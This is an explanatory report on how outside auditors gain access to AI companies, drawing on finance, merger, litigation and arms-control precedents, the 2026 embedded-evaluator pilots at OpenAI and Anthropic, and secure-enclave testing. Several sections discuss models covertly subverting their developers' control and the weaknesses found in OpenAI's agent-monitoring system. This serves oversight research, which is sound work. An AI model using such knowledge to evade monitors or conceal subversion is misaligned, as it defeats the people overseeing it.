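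Audit firms also face inspection. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. According to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for PCAOB Materials* (2015), the previous overseer had blamed its weakness partly on private litigants, who wanted its files for lawsuits against accounting firms. Under the 2002 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, documents that anyone prepares for a PCAOB inspection are confidential and privileged, so litigants cannot use them as evidence. WilmerHale's *Court Considers Sarbanes-Oxley Act Privilege for PCAOB Inspections* describes a case in which a Missouri court applied the rule to papers that the audit firm KPMG had prepared for PCAOB inspectors. An audit firm can therefore be candid with an inspector without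 helping people who are suing it.

The U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to publish its findings "in appropriate detail" while protecting confidential information. The board keeps defects in a firm's quality controls out of the public report if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives firms a reason to act quickly.

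Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves audits. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better audits than those the board was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. That comparison is suggestive at best, since auditors in other countries also differ in other ways. In another study, inspections drove lower-quality auditors out of the market.

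Financial audits have also failed badly, and not always for lack of access. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a large client to lose and was partly checking work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, and conclude that auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. An AI auditor should therefore either get unusually deep access or state that the audit does not cover deception.

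Confidentiality fails in two ways. The first is misuse inside the audit firm, which can happen without anyone disclosing information outside it. *Protecting client confidentiality* (Wales, 2026), written for the British accountancy body ICAEW, refers to recent cases outside the UK in which firms used client information for their own benefit. Wales proposes asking whether the client would reasonably expect the firm to use or share the information in that way.

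Confidentiality can also hide a bad audit. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the monitors missed major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Outside researchers and campaign groups could not check the audits because they were confidential. AI audits most need an equivalent of the PCAOB to address this problem. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. The OpenAI Foundation committee that will receive Transluce's complete report can't fill this role, because it belongs to the organisation under examination and because reading a report is a much weaker check than re-examining the evidence behind it.

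### Company mergers

A company that wants to buy a rival needs to see the rival's costs, prices and contracts to decide what to pay. If the deal falls through, the two go back to competing, and the would-be buyer still knows what it read. Lawyers deal with this by setting up clean rooms and clean teams. A clean room is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining sensitive information. A clean team is the people allowed to enter it, and the company keeps them out of any decision in which they could use what they have seen.

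*Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018), by staff of the FTC, the US competition authority, describes how a company for sale can let a bidder's "clean team" examine its secrets. Nobody responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning may join the team, and outside lawyers vet every member, including late additions. The seller releases information in stages, showing a little to many bidders early on and more to the few who remain. It also checks whether bidders could piece together a secret from documents that are harmless separately, and prevents them from downloading or emailing anything.

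The clean team then reports to the buyer's managers, but only in a form that hides the details. For example, it might tell them that a merger would cut shipping costs by a tenth without revealing what any one customer pays. A lawyer reviews the report before it leaves the team. When the process ends, bidders destroy the documents and should also destroy their own analysis of them, because a spreadsheet built from a rival's prices can be as useful as the prices themselves.

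Competition law backs these rules. In one case, the chief executives of two merging hair-transplant companies repeatedly exchanged information about future products, price floors and discounts. The FTC did not object to the merger but charged one of the companies over the exchange. In another, two makers of aluminium tubes shared customer-specific prices in markets with few competitors, and the FTC challenged both the merger and the sharing. These cases show the legal consequences of sharing too freely, but they provide little evidence of how often a properly run clean team leaks. The FTC's staff did complain that companies set up safeguards and then fail to follow them consistently.

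Brundage and colleagues propose clean rooms and clean teams for AI audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes detailed arrangements for auditors who report to a developer's board. General auditors would read policies and governance documents through the company's ordinary systems. Only technical evaluators would see model weights, records of dangerous-capability tests and the forensics of security incidents. They would work on a virtual desktop without a clipboard, external drives or access to outside networks. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, they would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

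Gomez and colleagues cite the FTC guidance as a precedent, but they draw much more on its advice about securing the room than on its advice about choosing the team. Their clean-room controls restrict copying, log what evaluators do, and protect the integrity of the evidence, but none covers what evaluators work on afterwards. The FTC's staff put at least as much weight on who the people are, which matters for AI audits because a secure room can't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method. If an AI audit used a clean team in the FTC's sense, anyone who had read one developer's training code would be barred from advising a competitor on training for some period afterwards. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing. Such restrictions would make audits harder to staff, since few people can audit training code well and developers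 want to hire the same people.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using an AI system to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly, and its output could serve the same purpose as a clean team's summary. For the claim about graders in the previous section, the system could report how many grader inputs contained the model's reasoning without revealing the training tasks. The auditor would need some way to test the system, such as planted examples, particularly if it is the developer's own model.

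### Software lawsuits

A company that accuses a rival of copying its software or infringing its patents usually has to examine the rival's source code to prove it. Courts in the United States allow this under a protective order, which specifies who may see the material and what they may do with it. The federal trial court for Northern California, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent and trade-secret cases. Under its terms, a code review goes roughly as follows:

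1. The owner labels its material by sensitivity. The most restricted labels are for "attorneys' eyes only" material and for source code.
2. The other side's outside lawyers may see this material, but its engineers and executives generally may not. If the lawyers want help from an outside expert, they must disclose the expert's recent employers and clients, and the owner can object.
3. The reviewers read and search the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet or network connection. They may not copy it to any device.
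4. They can ask for printouts of the limited portions they need for court papers, and they keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.
5. Anyone who has seen the most sensitive technical material may not help to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

The last rule serves the same purpose as a clean team. A lawyer who knows a rival's unreleased features could draft a patent to cover them, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. Barring the lawyer from that work is simpler than trying to prove afterwards what they remembered.

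The judge enforces the arrangement on both sides, by punishing leaks and by ordering owners to produce code they would rather withhold. Reciprocity also helps, because in many of these cases each side has to show its secrets to the other. A secured room does not prevent leaks through badly redacted documents. In the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm failed to black out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences in an expert report, and Samsung employees gained access to it. In 2014 the court ordered the firm to reimburse legal costs.

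AI developers have already accepted this kind of inspection under pressure from courts. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it examine training data on a secured computer without internet access. In a separate case, lawyers for *The New York Times* told a court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results that the newspaper's experts had stored on a machine OpenAI provided. OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper's side had requested. Whoever was at fault, inspectors who work on the owner's equipment need their own protected record of what they find.

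Inspectors also need some privacy. The Northern California order lets the owner of the code watch reviewers, but only to make sure that nobody copies it. It is still unsettled how much privacy AI evaluators should have. Gomez and colleagues would log all evaluator activity, while Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the developer can't observe the tests. A third party could make both possible by holding the logs and opening them only when it suspects a leak.

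A voluntary AI audit has no judge to settle disputes over access. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators who could quickly decide whether a request is reasonable. Unless a contract makes the mediator's decision binding, the developer can still refuse, and the auditor can do little more than report the refusal.

### Arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to work between governments that may regard each other as enemies. Any member state that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But the site might be a chemical plant with valuable trade secrets or a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention therefore allows managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see.

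The convention's verification annex lists measures that the inspected state may propose. It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter instead of seeing them all. Because the inspectors choose, the state cannot steer them to a few buildings with no evidence of violations. Drawing training records at random protects an AI auditor in the same way.

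If the inspected state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means. For example, a plant that covers a machine might let inspectors test residue from its drain. An AI audit contract could impose a similar duty. The developer could hide how it scores training tasks if it offered another way to establish whether graders saw the model's reasoning. Without such a duty, a developer can end an inquiry by claiming confidentiality, and the auditor may have to qualify its conclusions.

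Managed access has detailed rules but a thin track record. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so the procedure was tested only in exercises. Access to declared sites also can't reveal what a state has left off its list. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and international investigators held its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack. In an AI audit, the equivalent would be a training run that the developer doesn't disclose.

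Inspectors themselves can leak secrets. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover in the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. It is reasonable for an AI developer to worry about who else an auditor works for.

Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because a shroud that hides a warhead's design also hides whether it is a warhead. If two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads, an inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a real one. Radiation measurements could show this, but they would also reveal how the weapon is built. An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, or with a stored measurement of a known warhead. It then shows the inspector only a green or red light.

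The host country fears that the device records the secret measurement, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show green. The host will also be reluctant to let the inspector take away a device that has measured a warhead, so the inspector can't easily check it afterwards. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002 but never brought them into routine use.

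An AI auditor could use the same idea by running an agreed program over the developer's confidential training logs to check whether any grader saw the model's reasoning. The auditor would receive only a yes or no. The same difficulties would arise. The auditor would need to know that the program is the agreed one and that the logs are genuine and complete, and the answer would not reveal any fault that the question didn't cover.

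In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly hopeful about verifying agreements between states on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without revealing what it is used for, and starting with an incomplete inspection system that already has the legal authority to close its gaps once governments want to. Starting with an incomplete system also makes sense for company audits, since extending a modest pilot is easier than inventing a system in a crisis.

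States accept arms control inspectors partly because their rivals must accept them too, a condition that company audits mostly lack. A developer that opens its training records to an auditor learns nothing about its competitors' safety unless they do the same. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their AI systems, and suggest that independent auditors could act as intermediaries and confirm that each side is following the rules. Such auditors could do the same for competing companies, but each company would have to trust people who had also seen its rivals' secrets.

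## What were outside auditors allowed to see inside AI companies in 2026?

At the start of 2026, outside auditors of leading AI companies mostly tested finished models or read what the companies gave them. For example, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could check this material for gaps and contradictions, but because all of it came from Anthropic, the material was unlikely to reveal an error the company had missed.

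By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to let auditors work inside the company. The terms vary widely between agreements, even among OpenAI's own.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

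Two researchers needed only three weeks to tell OpenAI things it didn't know about one of its safety systems. No customer could have done this, because customers never see the code that monitors the company's agents. But such findings go out of date quickly. OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise, and the researchers assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July. They announced their results on 22 October, ten weeks after finishing.

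Three weeks was long by the standards of that summer. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the speed of AI development. Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research interpreted these pledges as covering training, evaluation and deployment, far more than the monitoring system that METR and Redwood had examined.

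Nobody had defined "employee-like access" precisely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September, describes it as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. METR was more specific in October. Mother Jones reports that METR ideally wanted outside researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

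METR's version of employee-like access doesn't include everything. An auditor, like an employee who studies deception in models, has no need for the files on chip purchases. How much an auditor would see depends on how strictly the company restricts its own staff. In a company with a shared code repository like OpenAI's, an outsider with a researcher's ordinary rights could learn a great deal unrelated to the audit. A developer that tightens its internal security can therefore offer employee-like access at a lower risk.

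Auditors wanted more than access. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every frontier developer to let evaluators examine its models, any serious incidents, and its training, deployment and oversight practices. Under its conditions:

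- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the other terms of the work.

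Four days later OpenAI published its own terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

GovAI asked for more than a series of pilots. It wanted continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, covering how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned (act as their developers intend). At the end of September, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

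### Anthropic's evaluators

METR has employee-like access at Anthropic under an arrangement that became public on 15 October. Anthropic's other outside evaluators include Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats.

The label matches Anthropic's pledge, but it doesn't establish that METR sees more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how many METR staff are inside each company and for how long, whether they can read the training code and internal messages, and who can refuse their requests. METR's reports may include some of this information. In its review of the February risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. The same practice would show whether employee-like access had produced evidence that documents and answers could not.

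In early December, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that a second part of Amodei's essay set out what AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organisation examines a different subject under its own terms.

Apollo has the largest team whose size is public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is more than 15 times the effort of the summer pilot. Their subject is subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' attempts to align or control it. Apollo will assess four claims by OpenAI:

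1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, training data, test results, and records of how it had intervened in training. It also promised access to its monitoring systems, the behaviour they had flagged, and researchers who could explain the background. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will get relevant code and reinforcement learning results, with the rewards and any available reasoning.

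This is nearly what an auditor would need to check whether graders saw the model's chain of thought, if OpenAI counts the graders' inputs, or the code that assembles them, as "relevant".

The agreement limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can suggest staff to talk to, but OpenAI must authorise them. OpenAI may also withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is the most worrying, because the details of how OpenAI rewards its models are probably a trade secret and are also the best evidence on whether training encouraged subversion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

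METR's task is narrower. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. That freedom is valuable because an auditor who can follow up a strange transcript may find a problem that nobody thought to write into the contract. But METR can't follow the problem into another run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader successor to the summer pilot, but not on what it will cover.

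Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests, which the company runs after the main training, detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. A longer assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, should follow in early 2027, though the details are still open.

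Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its researchers will use its software to analyse the insides of models during training and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. It claims "deep access" to internal models and systems but does not define the phrase. ITPro notes that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

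This table compares the engagements. A dash marks a term that the accounts cited in this section leave open.

| Engagement | People and time | Place and equipment | Open to the auditors | Closed or restricted | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | On site with an escort; OpenAI devices that stayed there | Internal code and documentation | Only some technical staff available | – |
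| METR at Anthropic | –, public since 15 October | – | "Employee-like" access | – | – |
| Faculty and SecureBio at Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | On site; OpenAI equipment | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training records, monitoring systems | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; material withheld on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds; unauthorised staff | – |
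| METR at OpenAI | – | On site | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | On site; OpenAI devices and workspace | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Other models and tests, unless OpenAI agrees | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
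| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | On site | Internals of models during training | – | – |

Only Transluce's financial terms are clear. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't threaten to withhold a fee, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for computing power. METR has money from elsewhere. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

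Goodfire probably sees most of the models' internals, but it fits the open letter's conditions least well of the assessors, and its independence is the easiest to question. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good independently. The refusal counts in its favour, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

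### How the companies guard against leaks to rivals

CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to competitors. Every measure against such leaks limits the audit in some way.

When evaluators work on a developer's computers that never leave its building, they can't lose the devices while traveling, and an attacker who breaks into the auditor's own network won't find the developer's files there. Attackers do target auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But working on the developer's computers also leaves the auditor's notes and unfinished analysis in the hands of the company being audited, and the auditor may have to do without familiar software.

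An escort, like the one in the summer pilot, can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or wandering into a meeting about an unrelated product. But the escort also learns what the evaluator is interested in, and if that reaches the team under examination, its staff can prepare their answers. Engineers may also be less frank with a colleague listening. One remedy is to choose escorts from the security department and forbid them to discuss the audit with anyone else. Long engagements also require a lot of escort time, and one escort for each member of Apollo's team would take two years of working time.

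OpenAI must review and approve the Transluce staff who come on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This could keep out someone who is about to join a competitor, but also a tough critic, since almost anyone with experience in AI has worked with some company that OpenAI competes with. Former OpenAI researchers would make particularly good auditors because they know where to look, but they may be the people the company least wants back, and an auditor that expects objections may not propose them. Transluce has some protection because it can take disagreements about conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it would have more if OpenAI had to give written reasons for each rejection.

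OpenAI included conflict disclosures in its protocols for the November pilots. An evaluator who consults for a rival, or whose spouse works for one, can then stay away from the material that would help that rival most. Disclosure takes some privacy from the audit's staff but otherwise burdens the audit little. It can prevent a leak only if someone acts on the information.

The signatories of the open letter, by contrast, wanted disclosure so that readers would know whether an evaluator has grounds to favour the developer. Apollo, for example, has worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience probably makes its team better at the job, but it also means Apollo is partly assessing a field of work it has contributed to. A form that only OpenAI sees protects the company's secrets, but readers can't use it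 to judge whether the evaluator might be biased.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for **cooling-off periods**. These usually ban evaluators from working for a competitor for some time after the audit, so that the methods they remember are out of date by the time they change jobs. This is the only one of these measures that deals directly with memory after the work has ended. It also makes audits harder to staff, because six weeks at OpenAI would not be worthwhile for a researcher who then had to turn down jobs for a year or two. Extending the ban to jobs at the audited company would also protect the audit, because an evaluator who hopes to work there may go easy on it.

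A ban on working at two AI developers at once makes sense for individual auditors, because someone who reads OpenAI's and Anthropic's training code on the same day could accidentally mix up the two. Applying the ban to whole organisations would do much more damage, because METR has agreements with both companies and would have to give up one of them.

Even a ban that applies only to individuals is a burden in a small field. METR would need two teams with the same skills, and the teams could not tell each other what they had seen. METR would lose much of the benefit of comparing companies, such as noticing that one developer's monitors catch a problem that another's miss.

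### Does OpenAI's access match what Altman promised?

Critics answered within days that it does not. Transluce, one of the assessors, had already said much the same in its announcement, which described its access as going beyond what external evaluators have generally had but "not comparable" to an employee's.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, includes criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She argued that employees help an outsider find blind spots.

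Mowshowitz makes similar points about Slack and the short duration of the pilots, and adds the more serious criticism that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The open letter had called for this kind of examination, and tests of a model, however deep, can't replace it. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week there he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation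 and know how an outside team works there.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it cites come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

OpenAI replies that deep access matters more than broad access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

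If a developer claims that training did not encourage subversion, six people who can read the training records will get further in checking this than sixty who can read everyone's messages. Slack also contains personal data, legal discussions and details of unrelated products, which are good reasons not to open all of it. But to set a narrow scope, somebody has to know in advance where the problem is. When OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally showed graders the chain of thought, no one could have included the error in an auditor's terms of reference, because no one had noticed it. An employee might have come across a puzzled message about it by chance. As a compromise, OpenAI could let assessors search agreed channels for agreed terms, excluding personal and legal messages.

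The argument about standards is weaker. By November OpenAI could draw on the open letter, GovAI's recommendations, and proposals from METR and Apollo, although the industry had not settled on a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum had also already published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions. The lack of an agreed standard can explain why the details of the pilots differ, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see.

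OpenAI may not see the pilots as fulfilling that pledge. Its announcement linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord. He takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign that the company is backing away from it, though he hopes he is wrong. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls METR's part extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

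### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives both sides. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

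According to Chen, the evaluators can see OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, and can contact staff. Chen says Apollo can also ask for more. METR is due to examine the same kind of run. If Apollo and METR study the same run, they can compare their conclusions, as the open letter recommended.

One run is not enough for Apollo's purposes, however. It could provide good evidence on whether that stage of training encouraged subversion, and perhaps on whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. But it can't establish that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of what models did when employees used them. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend. In a memo, Nightingale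 called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Meinke and Chen may be describing the same access, which Chen treats as the start of the work and Meinke treats as all that OpenAI is willing to give. OpenAI said in November that Apollo would proceed in two stages, and the materials it listed were for the first. Those materials also included test results and a selection of models, but neither appears in Infobae's account of Chen's reply. OpenAI has not specified which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate, and neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

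A dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers would resolve most of the uncertainty about what Apollo was allowed to see. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and it was openly arguing about them less than three weeks after the announcement. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, and there was no date for Apollo's final report.

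## Can secure hardware let each side keep its secrets during a test?

Suppose an auditor has written 500 secret questions to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditor sends them through the developer's interface, they arrive on the developer's machines as plain text and may end up in training data. The auditor could avoid this by using its own computers to run the model, but the developer would have to hand over the weights.

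Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the auditor each need information that the other wants to keep private. They found that existing ways of giving auditors access rarely protect the auditor's private information.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 language models. A developer can promise not to log an auditor's test questions, but the auditor can't check that the promise is kept. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the test without showing the developer the questions, though Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

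### A test in a secure enclave, step by step

A secure enclave hides its contents from the machine's operator by encrypting everything it holds in memory with a key that exists only inside the chip. The operator can still switch the enclave off. The chip also derives a private signing key from secret numbers that its maker burns into it during manufacture, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report of exactly which software the enclave is running.

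With the 500 questions, a test would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the code, including how it scores the replies and what result it releases. The auditor can write and debug it on a mock model with the same interface.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud provider's machine.
3. The hardware measures the software as it loads. It computes a hash of each layer, from the operating system to the test program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character.
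4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expected. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The report includes a public encryption key that the enclave created when it started. The developer uses the key to send the weights and the auditor uses it to send the questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
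6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the agreed code copies every question into a file for the developer, the chip will still sign a valid report for it. Someone therefore has to read the code and rebuild it from source to confirm that its hash matches the one in the report.

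The code that runs a model may itself be a trade secret because it can reveal the model's architecture, so the developer may not want the auditor to read it. In Trask and colleagues' design, the developer can black out the sensitive parts, and a tool checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions. The approved functions include basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, but none that can send data out of the enclave. The auditor doesn't learn how the model works but can be confident that the hidden code won't pass on the test questions.

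### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without handing it over, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of an NVIDIA H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

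The trial used GPT-2, a public 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and dataset, the two organisations reviewed and approved the code, and only the researcher received the result.

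With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The trial did not hide the model's architecture, and five rows were far too few to measure performance. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with anything valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the central milestone of protecting real confidential assets.

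On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones and ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

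The other evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that employs Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the AI Assurance Levels. AVERI drew on a reserve of questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies, so they saw more than a total score.

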